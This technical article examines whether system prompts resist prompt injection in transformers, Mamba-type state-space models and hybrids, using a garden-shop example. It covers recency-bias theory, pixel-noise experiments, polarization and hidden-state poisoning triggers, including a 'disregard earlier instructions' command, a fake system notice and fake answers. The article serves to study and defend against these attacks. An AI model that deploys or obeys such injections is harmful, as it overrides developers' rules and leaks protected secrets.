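# How well system prompts resist prompt injection in transformers, state-space models and hybrids

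## System prompts, injection and the architectures compared

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's text to give a language model its task, its rules and sometimes secrets. Companies use it to adapt one general model to jobs such as chat, coding and customer service without retraining. Prompt injection is input text written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. How well the system prompt resists such input depends on the model's training and may also depend on its architecture, meaning how its layers carry information from earlier text to later text. Most language models are transformers, which can access every earlier piece of text directly. A growing number contain recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size.

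In an invented example, the developer for a garden-tool shop writes a system prompt with two rules: the assistant discusses only the shop's goods, and it keeps the staff discount code FERN20 secret. A customer asks the price of a spade and claims that the first rule no longer applies. Software joins the two texts into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with the developer's text first, and the model adds its answer to the end, one token at a time. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer from the security company HiddenLayer, describes this joining step. Special marker tokens separate the system, user and answer segments, but the model still receives one continuous sequence.

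The model computes a probability for the next token given all the tokens before it, p(x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t). The developer's rule and the customer's claim both enter that expression as tokens with positions. The expression has no variable for who wrote a token and no term that penalizes violating the first sentence more than violating the last. Ordinary training text is also inconsistent about whether early statements still hold later. A contract's opening terms apply through its final page, but a later email often cancels an earlier one, and a story that mentions a secret at the start tends to reveal it by the end.

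A marker is just another token, and a model gives the text after it more authority only after training on examples where that text takes priority. Yeung reports that many models also give more authority to text that follows typed imitations of the markers, though the effect is weaker than with real ones.

### Four kinds of failure

The shop's assistant can fail in four ways, which studies often mix. It can break a system rule, for instance by discussing football because the customer insisted. It can leak its prompt, and attempts to make it do so are called prompt extraction. It can produce content that it was trained to refuse to everyone, such as instructions for a weapon, and input written to cause this is called a jailbreak. It can also lose a fact, and so give the wrong code, FERN02, to a member of staff who is entitled to the right one.

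A system-prompt test measures resistance to prompt injection, and also to prompt leakage if the system prompt orders secrecy. Jailbreak tests instead target refusals that come from training and would be there even with an empty system prompt. A model can also lose a fact without being attacked. This can be mistaken for security, because a model that has lost a discount code cannot leak it.

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test collection also from HiddenLayer, uses an instruction hierarchy in which system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text from tools and documents. It counts injection, prompt extraction and jailbreaks alike as failures of this hierarchy when the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. However, its scoring puts disclosure in its own category, separate from format, permitted topics, accuracy and tool use. Some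 test messages request the violation directly, while others prompt it indirectly, as when the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples.

### How attention and recurrence carry earlier text

In each attention layer of a transformer, every token yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position t, the layer compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to t, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

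o_t = Σ_(i≤t) a_(t,i) v_i, with a_(t,i) proportional to exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. If the shop's model needs the discount code, a query that matches the code's key can fetch its value from 50 tokens back or from 5,000. Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes this as direct access, by content, to every preceding token. It also says that computation grows with the square of the text's length and that the store of keys and values (the KV cache) grows with every token. Being able to retrieve an instruction does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The customer's tokens and the developer's draw on the same total weight, and training determines which prevail.

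Recurrent models do without the growing store. They carry the past forward in a fixed-size array of numbers, the hidden state h. In a state-space model (SSM), the update for each token is

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The vector x_t represents the current token, and h_(t-1) is the state the layer carries over from earlier tokens. A_t scales the old state, setting how much of it survives the step. B_t sets how strongly the new token enters the state, and which parts it enters. C_t reads the output y_t from the updated state. The layer keeps no separate copy of the token, so the developer's rule reaches the answer only through its contribution to h. That contribution is multiplied by another A for every later token, and if those factors are below one, it shrinks exponentially with distance.

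Early SSMs used the same A, B and C for every token. Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, the best-known SSM family, in 2023. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) identify its main innovation as letting these parameters depend on the input. The layer computes a step size from the current token and uses it to compute both A_t and B_t. A large step erases much of the old state and writes the new token in strongly, while a step near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. In principle, a Mamba model can therefore learn to carry the discount code across a long stretch of small talk. But the customer's tokens also affect A_t and B_t, so an attacker's text helps determine how much of the developer's text the state retains.

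RWKV, another recurrent family, alternates two kinds of module. The time-mixing module carries information from token to token with a form of linear attention. It has keys and values, as a transformer does, but adds them into a running state instead of keeping each one. The channel-mixing module does roughly the same job as a transformer's feed-forward layer, which transforms the numbers at each position. Paulo and colleagues note that version 4 of RWKV kept a vector as its state and version 5 a matrix, which can hold more.

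Many recent models use Gated DeltaNet, which *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes as a variant of the linear transformer based on Mamba-2. Its state is a matrix S that links keys to values. In the notation of the Qwen Team,

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Like the basic update, this one multiplies the old state by a factor and adds a term for the new token. Both α_t, which fades the whole state, and β_t, which sets the strength of the write, lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. Before writing, the layer looks up what the state already holds under the key k_t and stores only the difference between that and the new value, so a later token with a similar key replaces part of the earlier entry instead of adding to it. A customer's counter-rule could displace the developer's rule in this way if the two had similar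 keys, but the equation alone does not show that they would.

Hybrid models mix recurrent layers with attention layers. Jamba interleaves the two, Qwen3.5 places one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, and Falcon-H1 runs attention and an SSM side by side in each block. A system prompt can therefore affect the answer through the attention layers' KV cache or through the recurrent state. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested these separately in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a context, kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a dictionary value or a list item with the KV cache alone, but accuracy fell to zero with the recurrent state alone.

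The pattern reversed for an instruction to answer only in a given language. Models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the KV cache. Models with only the KV cache could name the required language correctly and still answer in English. Afendulev and colleagues concede that resetting one memory puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training, so they also paired the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. On at least 99% of items, the answer took its fact from the first context and its language from the second.

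This is good evidence that a model can retain a rule and fail to act on it, so lost facts and broken rules need separate tests. The evidence comes from two small models and harmless instructions about language and persona, with no attacker involved. Attention and recurrence also do not seem to have fully separate roles. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear-attention layers in hybrids help build the query that attention uses for lookup, so recurrence also helps retrieve facts.

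Several large open-weight models of 2026 are hybrids. The biggest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer Kimi (2026) says it builds on Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 such layers out of 93, a number that did not change in November's K3.1 Pro. According to Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the model combines sparse and linear attention. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, counts 34 Kimi Delta layers and 11 attention layers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps Qwen3.5's three-to-one ratio. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family relies most on recurrence. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), its models are mostly Mamba-2 layers and feed-forward "expert" layers, with only a few attention layers.

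Models with no attention are rare. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* tallied 138 model descriptions in early December 2026. Of these, 23 had DeltaNet-type or similar linear-attention layers and nine had Mamba or related layers, but only one, xLSTM 7B, had no self-attention. For anyone choosing a model, the practical question is therefore how well hybrids resist injection. Purely recurrent models matter more as a clean test of the mechanism, because in them the system prompt can affect the answer only through the recurrent state.

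### Training stages, attack success rate and the confound

A base model has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. When Yeung gave the base model Llama 3.1 8B a one-word greeting, it tried to continue the text where an assistant would have replied. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of instructions and good answers, laid out with the role markers. Next, feedback training adjusts the model using human or automatic judgements of its answers, often by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) follows this order, with pre-training on 20 trillion tokens, then supervised fine-tuning (a form of instruction tuning), reinforcement learning and a final stage of learning from several teacher models.

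Models learn both to refuse harmful requests and to prioritize the system prompt mainly in the later stages of training. Developers can teach that priority with example conversations in which a user tries to override the system prompt and the model keeps following it. An injection test on a base model, which hasn't gone through these stages, may show something about how an architecture weighs early text against late text, but it is a poor guide to how a finished assistant will behave.

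Such tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. If 15 of 100 attempts get the shop's assistant to reveal FERN20, the rate is 15%. For the same model, the rate per attacker can be several times the rate per attempt. An attacker with ten independent tries at 15% each would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. A model can also have a low rate because it is incompetent, since one that answers every message with gibberish never reveals the code. A careful test therefore also includes harmless requests.

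McCauley and colleagues include such controls and report compliance rather than failure. Compliance averaged 84.6% across 32 model configurations when a user's request challenged a system rule. The implied failure rate of 15.4% is not an attack success rate against a determined opponent. The tests use a single user message built from templates, and the average gives each category of rule equal weight. The strictest version of the tests also requires a scripted refusal, so a model that follows the rule but words its refusal differently still fails.

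Architectures are also hard to compare because models that differ in architecture usually differ in data, size, instruction tuning and feedback training too, and any of these can change the attack success rate. Even models in the same family differ. NVIDIA pre-trained Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, and the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, overall compliance, including conflicts with text from tools, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. With a range that wide, a gap between one Mamba model and one transformer is weak evidence about architecture. The hidden state may cause the gap, or the transformer's developers may have put more work into instruction tuning.

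Training models alike removes much of the doubt about whether architecture explains a difference in their results. The Qwen Team compared the general ability of three 28-layer models of 25 billion parameters, each pre-trained on 400 billion tokens and then on 80 billion more with longer texts. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the full-attention transformer on eight of nine benchmarks, averaging 53.8% against 49.9%. The team caution that the results do not isolate which component caused each improvement, and none of the benchmarks tests a system prompt against a hostile user. Paulo and colleagues matched their models to study methods for inspecting and steering a model from the inside. They fine-tuned a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters and a transformer of about 3 billion, both pre-trained on the SlimPajama dataset, for a one-to-one comparison.

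## The prediction that recency bias defeats system prompts

A system prompt comes before everything else the model reads, so in a recurrent model its traces have passed through more updates than any other text by the time the model answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes state-space models (SSMs) unusually easy to attack. They prove that in most SSM layers a token's influence falls exponentially with distance, so late tokens influence the output far more than early ones, an effect called recency bias. They predict that an attacker can bypass the system prompt by putting instructions at the end of the input, and that instruction tuning and feedback training may not fix this weakness.

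Wang and colleagues proved something weaker than the prediction that recency bias defeats system prompts. Their proof limits how much influence an early token can have within one layer, but the limit can be so loose that it hardly matters over a normal conversation. They also ran their security experiments on small image classifiers rather than language models.

### The theorem

Wang and colleagues write the layer as

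h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t b_t(x_t)

y_t = c_t(h_t)

This is the basic SSM update with the step size Δ_t written separately and general functions, b_t and c_t, for writing to the state and reading from it. The paper measures how much the token at position s matters to the output at position t by the size of the derivative, |∂y_t/∂x_s|, which is how far the output moves relative to a very small change in x_s.

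The theorem assumes that the inputs stay within a bounded range, that the layer's parameters vary smoothly with the input, and that every A_t is a diagonal matrix with entries strictly between 0 and 1. A diagonal A_t scales each number in the state separately, without mixing them. Under these conditions,

|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ C exp(−k(t−s)), with k = log(1/A_max)

A_max is the largest entry in any of the A_t, and C does not depend on s or t. The exponential is the product of t−s copies of A_max, one for each token the layer has read since s.

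The proof starts by unrolling the recurrence. At step t, token s's contribution to the state is A_t A_(t-1) … A_(s+1) Δ_s b_s(x_s). Each of the t−s factors of A is at most A_max, so their product is at most A_max^(t−s). In Mamba, token s also has an indirect effect, because it helps determine A_s, which rescales the contributions of all earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues show that this effect decays at the same rate, since the rescaled contributions pass through the same later factors. An earlier proof of exponential decay covered only layers whose A does not depend on the input, which excluded Mamba.

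Mamba, S4, RetNet and early versions of RWKV all meet the condition on A_t by design. Factors below 1 keep the computation stable on long inputs. They also suit ordinary text, where recent words usually help most in predicting the next one.

### How fast early text fades

Whether this endangers a system prompt depends on A_max. The table shows the exponential part of the bound for three values.

| A_max | Tokens until half is left | Left after 50 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens |
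|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.61 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

Suppose the garden-tool shop's rule about its discount code appears 50 tokens before the answer. With a retention factor of 0.9 per token, almost none of the rule remains. With a factor of 0.999, almost all of it can remain, and more than a third can remain after 1,000 tokens of conversation.

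These are upper limits, so the true influence can be smaller. C also grows as A_max approaches 1, because one of its terms is proportional to A_max/(1 − A_max), which is 9 at A_max = 0.9 and 999 at 0.999. For a layer whose state decays slowly, the theorem therefore barely limits the system prompt's influence at the distances that matter in most chats. A_max is the largest factor anywhere in the layer, so one slowly decaying entry is enough to make the bound loose, even if the rest of the state decays within a few words.

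The bound alone can't show how quickly real models forget, so Wang and colleagues measured the derivatives. In Mamba models of several sizes, influence fell roughly exponentially with distance, both before training and throughout it. They also compared Mamba with the Pythia transformers at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of the input had the most influence and those in the middle the least, while Mamba's influential tokens clustered near the end. This is the paper's best evidence that exponential fading happens in real language models, but it concerns sensitivity to individual tokens, and the tests didn't include conflicting instructions.

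### Retrieval and image tests

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the fading makes a model lose information. They hid a false statement in a long document, such as one giving Madrid as the capital of France, and asked about it. Because the statement was false, a model could not get the expected answer from its training data. They tested Mamba-Codestral-7B, an SSM that accepts up to 256,000 tokens, and the transformer Mistral-7B. Mistral's accuracy stayed about the same wherever the statement appeared, while Mamba-Codestral did well when the statement was near the end of the document and worse when it was near the beginning.

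That fits the theorem, although the two models are not a matched pair. The test also measures how well models find facts, and the hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues studied could lose facts while still following a rule.

The security experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wang and colleagues turned each 32-by-32 image into a sequence of 1,024 pixel tokens, row by row, and added a final token whose output gives the class. They trained three-layer models on clean images, then replaced some pixels with random noise at test time. The last three columns below give the relative loss of accuracy.

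| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Noise on last 32 tokens | Noise on first 32 tokens | Noise on 32 middle tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 81% | 2% | 24% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 68% | 2% | 15% |
| H3 (an earlier SSM) | 65.4% | 13% | 0.03% | 8% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 8% | 23% | 14% |

Noise in the last row of pixels cut Mamba's accuracy to 12.6%, barely better than guessing. Even ten noisy tokens at the end cut it to 34.8%. As predicted, noise in late tokens hurt all three recurrent models more than noise in early tokens, and the difference was large.

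The results are much less uniform than "SSMs favour recent tokens" suggests. H3 lost less from noise at the end than the transformer lost from noise at the beginning. The transformer relied heavily on its first tokens, a known tendency of attention layers, and in a chat the developer writes the first tokens.

The pixels in the middle of the image lie about 500 tokens before the final token, and noise there still reduced Mamba's accuracy by a quarter. The model had therefore carried useful information across that distance with only three layers. Noise in the first row reduced accuracy much less, perhaps partly because that row is farther from the final token and partly because the top row of a photograph is often background.

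Something other than fading may also explain the collapse under late noise. Random noise is unlike anything in the models' training data, and it could have produced step sizes large enough to wipe the rest of the image from Mamba's state. The experiment cannot distinguish this effect from ordinary recency.

In a targeted variant, the researchers tried to make the models misclassify an image as a particular class, such as a horse, by replacing its first or last pixels with pixels from a horse picture. The recurrent models classified the result as a horse far more often when the horse pixels came last, while the transformer did so about equally often either way. The pattern held at both 25% and 47% replacement, and for other target classes. Replacing less than a quarter of the pixels generally had little effect. A quarter is a large share of an image, but a chat user can easily write more than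 a quarter of what the model reads.

### From images to system prompts

Wang and colleagues extend their argument to language models in a single paragraph. System prompts come before the user's text, and recent tokens influence SSMs more, so instructions that an attacker adds at the end can outweigh the developer's. Earlier tokens lose influence whatever the model's weights are, so training the model to respect system prompts may not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues call these attacks jailbreaks, though an attack that bypasses the system prompt is a prompt injection.

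The prediction's weakest assumption is that a model follows whichever instruction has more influence on its state. An image classifier has to combine all its tokens into one answer, so late pixels compete directly with early ones. A language model that reads "keep the code secret" and later "tell me the code" can treat the later text as a request that the earlier rule covers. This only requires the rule to leave a trace that later layers can recognize and amplify, so a faint but distinct trace could be enough. Whether a model does this depends on what it has learned, and pixel experiments provide little evidence about that.

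Trained SSMs also may not reliably favour late text. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as who likes whom, and asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was lowest for statements in the middle of the list and highest for those at the end and the beginning, and a system prompt comes at the beginning of the model's input.

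To find out how the model retained the first statement, they multiplied each channel's A_t factors together from the second token to the end of the list. A small set of channels, concentrated in a few layers, kept most of these products above 0.7. Over 100 tokens, that requires an average factor of about 0.996. When the researchers blocked the first statement from entering those channels, the model's recall of it dropped sharply, while blocking it from the same number of random channels made little difference. They found similar channels in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba. So training can produce factors close to 1 where they are useful, and the model depends on them.

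These channels did not fully protect the memory. Random tokens between the list and the question reduced recall at every position, and a user's message similarly separates the system prompt from the answer. The lists were also short, at most around 500 tokens, which may be why recall of the beginning was better than in the Mamba-Codestral test, which used long documents.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested seven models for position bias using prompts with as little meaning as possible. Each prompt repeated one token many times among random tokens and ended with that same token. They then measured which of the tokens that had followed it earlier the model expected next. They averaged the results over thousands of random prompts, so any differences had to come from position. Falcon-Mamba favoured early occurrences, while Mistral, a transformer, favoured late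 ones. Across the seven models, there was no consistent difference between transformers and recurrent models.

In another of their tests, the prompt held five short sequences with 200 random tokens between them and ended with the cue for one of the five. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba had the most trouble when the matching sequence was near the end, the opposite of what a simple recency bias predicts. The Mamba model in this test had only 130 million parameters, and random tokens are very different from instructions. Still, the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the task, not just the architecture.

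The theorem's bound also applies to only one layer, and language models stack dozens. A short memory in each layer does not imply a short memory in the model, because a lower layer can carry part of the rule a short distance and write it into the representation of a later token, from which the next layer can carry it further. As a rough example, a layer that averages over the past with a factor of 0.9 per token looks back nine tokens on average. A stack of 48 such layers, the number in Mamba 1.4B, looks back 432, although real layers are less regular than this.

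Wang and colleagues found much the same about depth when they pre-trained Mamba models of 140 to 550 million parameters with 16 to 72 layers. Deeper models made better use of long inputs, but performance fell again at 64 and 72 layers. The researchers attribute the drop to over-smoothing, in which each layer blends a token with its predecessors, so that after many layers the tokens become hard to tell apart. Adding layers can therefore help a model use longer inputs, but with some loss of detail. This blurring would probably affect a discount code sooner than a general rule about which topics to discuss.

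Training can change the rate of decay, although no setting of the weights takes a standard Mamba layer outside the theorem. Mamba computes A_t as exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned negative number and Δ_t is the step size for the current token. With A at −1, a step of 0.1 gives an A_t of about 0.90, and a step of 0.001 gives about 0.999. Training can change both A and how the step size responds to each token. In principle, a developer could therefore train a model to take very small steps in the channels that hold the system prompt, even while a user argues against the prompt.

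Wang and colleagues accept that input-dependent steps can bring A_max closer to 1, but they note that Mamba's values for A usually start as negative integers, which speeds up the decay, and they measured exponential fading throughout training. This is a reasonable worry about models trained only to predict text, but it isn't evidence about a model whose training included users trying to override the system prompt. An attacker can also influence the step size by choosing text meant to erase the state, which is a different threat from text that merely comes last.

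### Newer recurrent layers

The theorem requires a diagonal A_t, and several recurrent layers that developers now use do not have one. Mamba-3 still does. According to the comparison in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), it multiplies the whole state by a single decay factor, as Mamba-2 did. In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, the step that replaces part of an earlier entry mixes numbers within the state. RWKV-7 has a similar step. In Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, the update is

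S_t = S_(t-1) (diag(w_t) − κ_tᵀ(a_t ⊙ κ_t)) + v_tᵀ k_t

The vector w_t fades each channel of the state at its own rate, and each of its entries lies between about 0.545 and 1. The term with κ_t, the removal key, takes out part of what the state stores under that key, and a_t sets how much to remove in each channel. The last term writes the new entry.

Old text can still fade exponentially in models that don't meet the assumptions. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its old state by α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ), with both α_t and β_t between 0 and 1. If the key has length one, the part in brackets shrinks the state in the direction of the key and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, so it never enlarges the state. The old state therefore shrinks by at least the factor α_t at every token, and old text fades exponentially whenever α_t stays below some fixed value under 1. The same reasoning covers Kimi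 Delta Attention, which has a separate decay for each channel. It doesn't carry over directly to RWKV-7, because a_t makes the removal uneven across channels. Peng and colleagues report that the RWKV-7 update is stable, but we can't infer from stability alone how long a rule survives.

The clearest exception is the older DeltaNet, which has the replacement step but no general decay. Text stored under one key stays at full strength until later text arrives with a similar key. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) compared three 1.3-billion-parameter models at retrieving a passkey from 8,000 tokens. Avoiding decay helped on this task. DeltaNet scored 98.8%, compared with 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet, which adds decay, and 30.4% for Mamba-2, which has decay but no replacement step.

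The lack of decay did not help in general. In a harder version of the test, where the model had to find a number among 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet fell to 18.6%, while Mamba-2 scored 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that a state of fixed size can hold only a limited number of distinct entries, and that a layer without decay can't quickly clear outdated entries. A layer can therefore lose the system prompt's rule because other text crowds it out as well as because it fades, and a customer who writes enough text contributes to both.

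### A channel that never forgets

Wang and colleagues propose a fix called polarization. In each SSM layer, they hold one entry of A_t at 1 and another at 0, and train the rest. By holding an entry at 1, they deliberately break the theorem's assumption. A_max is then 1 and the rate k is zero, so whatever enters that part of the state stays at full strength.

The entry at 0 deals with over-smoothing by making one part of the state hold only the current token, so that part does not blend with earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest difference between hidden states is at most 1 − A_min^(T−1) times the largest difference between the encoded inputs, where A_min is the smallest factor and T is the length of the text. When every factor is close enough to 1, this multiplier is close to 0 and the states end up nearly identical. Setting one factor to 0 raises the multiplier to 1,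 so the bound no longer forces the states together.

They tested the idea on associative recall, in which a small Mamba reads pairs of keys and values and must then give the value for each key. The sequences were 1,024 tokens long and held 64, 128 or 256 pairs.

| Setting | Layers | Average recall | Recall with 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mamba | 2 | 72.1% | 36.0% |
| Standard Mamba | 4 | 71.6% | 33.5% |
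| One entry at 1 | 2 | 83.6% | 56.4% |
| One entry at 0 | 4 | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| One entry at 1, one at 0 | 2 | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| One entry at 1, one at 0 | 4 | 93.4% | 81.6% |

With two layers, the entry at 1 accounted for all the gain. The entry at 0 helped once the model was deeper, which fits the smoothing explanation. With four layers and both changes, average recall rose from 71.6% to 93.4%. This is good evidence that the decay was hurting recall and that a very small change to the layer can repair much of the damage.

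Wang and colleagues did not test polarization against prompt injection, so their result is not yet evidence of a defence. An entry fixed at 1 keeps a running sum of everything the layer writes to it. The sum preserves the shop's rule about the discount code, but it also preserves the customer's later claim that the rule no longer applies. Polarization takes away the attacker's advantage of coming last, but the model would still have to learn whose text has priority.

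### Stability to small errors

Another result about Mamba can sound reassuring about security. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that small changes to the input or state of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer do not grow exponentially as the layer reads on. The proof uses the Lyapunov exponent λ, which measures how fast two nearly identical runs of a system drift apart. After N steps, a difference of size ε is at most proportional to ε exp(Nλ), a bound that grows exponentially only if λ is positive.

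For Mamba, λ comes from the same product of A_t factors that appears in Wang and colleagues' theorem. It equals the learned number A times the average step size, for the state entry that decays most slowly. A is never positive and the step size is never negative, so λ can't be positive. If every factor is 0.99, λ is about −0.01, and an error shrinks to 61% of its size after 50 tokens. The developer's rule fades from the state at the same rate, because the same factors multiply both.

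Halloran and colleagues studied the rounding errors that arise when developers train models with less precise numbers to save memory. They fine-tuned Mamba and two families of transformers, Pythia and OpenELM, at full and reduced precision, in some runs training only a small set of added weights, and compared scores on a general knowledge test. Reduced precision changed Mamba's scores slightly less than the transformers' scores. In one common 16-bit format, Mamba's scores changed by 0.10 percentage points on average, compared with 0.14 for Pythia and 0.54 for OpenELM. In another, the figures were 0.18, 0.28 and 0.33. Without fine-tuning, Mamba and Pythia were about equally sensitive to reduced precision.

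None of this protects a system prompt, because the proof only shows that a tiny disturbance fades if the later tokens stay the same. A hostile user writes those later tokens and can make them as different as they like from what the developer expected. Their text also comes close to the answer, so few steps remain to damp its effect. Halloran and colleagues leave robustness to deliberate attacks for future work.

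## Overwriting the memory of Mamba models

Each token that a Mamba model reads helps determine how much of its state survives, so an attacker could use a few well-chosen tokens to clear most of the state at once, rather than wait for the system prompt to fade from it. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) calls this hidden-state poisoning and tests it on Mamba and Mamba-2. Short texts made the models worse at answering questions about what they had read earlier, but accuracy fell by only a few percentage points because the models were weak to begin with. Some of the results also suggest that the texts confused the models without erasing their memory.

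### How a few tokens can clear the state

For a state of one number, with A set to −1, Mamba's update is

h_t = e^(−Δ_t) h_(t-1) + (1 − e^(−Δ_t)) B x_t

With a step size Δ_t of 1.2, the layer keeps 30% of the old state and writes the new token at 70% of full strength.

Suppose the state is 8 after one system prompt and 3 after another. The attacker then adds tokens that each multiply the state by 0.3 and add 2.

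| Attack tokens read | State that began at 8 | State that began at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 2.899 | 2.858 |
| 6 | 2.861 | 2.857 |

After six tokens, the gap between the two states has shrunk from 5 to less than 0.004, so the rest of the model has almost no information left to distinguish the two prompts. A transformer could still look up the system prompt in its KV cache, but a pure Mamba model has no such cache.

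The general proof works the same way. Let ρ be the largest factor by which any of the attacker's tokens scales any part of the state. After L tokens, the old content is at most ρ^L times its original size. Let m be the largest amount that one of these tokens can write, and put that token last. Its contribution is larger than everything left of the old state h once

L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

Two tokens are enough in the example, but if ρ were 0.999, the attacker would need about 1,400. The proof therefore shows that enough tokens can swamp the old state, but not that a short text can. A short attack needs tokens that cause large steps in every part of the state, including long-lived channels like those Airlangga and colleagues found in Falcon Mamba. Swamping the old state also doesn't fully erase it. After two tokens in the example, the new content outweighs the old, but the states are still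 0.45 apart.

Le Mercier and colleagues ran an automated search for six-token sequences that would dominate the state in Mamba-2.8b's first block. They compared the state after an abstract plus the sequence with the state after the sequence alone. In the best of 100 runs, the cosine similarity was 0.997, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. Similarity approached 1 roughly exponentially with each added token, as the theory predicts. The sequences were gibberish, and the search covered only the first of the model's 64 blocks, each of which has its own state.

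### RoBench-25 and the results for Mamba

To test whether a model loses information it needs, the researchers built RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Each abstract has one question answered "True" and one answered "False". GPT-5 wrote the questions, a person checked them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them again. The abstracts were recent enough that the models could not have seen them in training.

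Each prompt contains a target abstract, then a trigger (the attacker's short text), then up to six unrelated abstracts, and finally the question. The score is

score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

A model that guesses scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 1. One point on this scale equals half a point of accuracy, so small changes look larger than they would in accuracy.

The seven triggers use plain language. One is a command to disregard earlier instructions, and another imitates a system notice about spam. The other five contain a fake answer, which is text written as if the model had already replied, usually to report an error or a loss of memory.

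Prompts can also include two defences: a warning at the start to ignore any later instruction to forget, and a reminder just before the question that names the target abstract and asks the model to remember it. The warning is the closest thing in this experiment to a system instruction, because it comes first and sets a rule for handling hostile text. The table gives Mamba-2.8b's scores, with averages calculated from the published results.

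| Prompt | No trigger | Command to disregard | Fake system notice | Five fake answers (average) | All seven triggers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 0.242 | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| Reminder only | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Warning only | 0.192 | 0.175 | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.120 |
| Both | 0.208 | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.095 | 0.119 |

Without either defence, the triggers cut Mamba's average score by 62%. This corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 62.1% to 54.5%, or from slightly better than guessing to barely better. Fake answers caused most of the drop, while the direct command to disregard earlier instructions had little effect.

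Each entry for a single trigger is based on 240 answers, so chance could move it by about 0.12 in either direction. The averages vary less, and the loss from fake answers is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

A fault in the scoring code originally made the fake system notice seem to be the strongest trigger, with a score of zero. Under that trigger, the code cut the first letter off every answer and then marked all 960 wrong. When Le Mercier and colleagues read the answers properly, accuracy was 59.7%, close to the 61.5% without a trigger. For the prompts with only the reminder, this correction reduces the average drop from 54% to 40%.

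### The comparison with transformers

Pythia-2.8b looks like an ideal transformer to compare with Mamba-2.8b. Both are base models of the same size that accept the same length of text and were trained on the same dataset, The Pile. With neither defence, Pythia's average score rose from 0.033 without a trigger to 0.053 with one. Le Mercier and colleagues describe this as a 41% improvement, though the published scores give closer to 60%, and contrast it with Mamba's decline.

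Pythia's improvement, from 51.7% to 52.6% accuracy, means very little because the model was answering almost at random. The score also counts anything below chance as zero, so a model that guessed on 240 questions would average about 0.026, close to Pythia's score without a trigger. Because Pythia barely retrieved anything from the abstract, a trigger could hardly make it do worse. Its results therefore can't show whether a transformer trained like Mamba would resist the attack.

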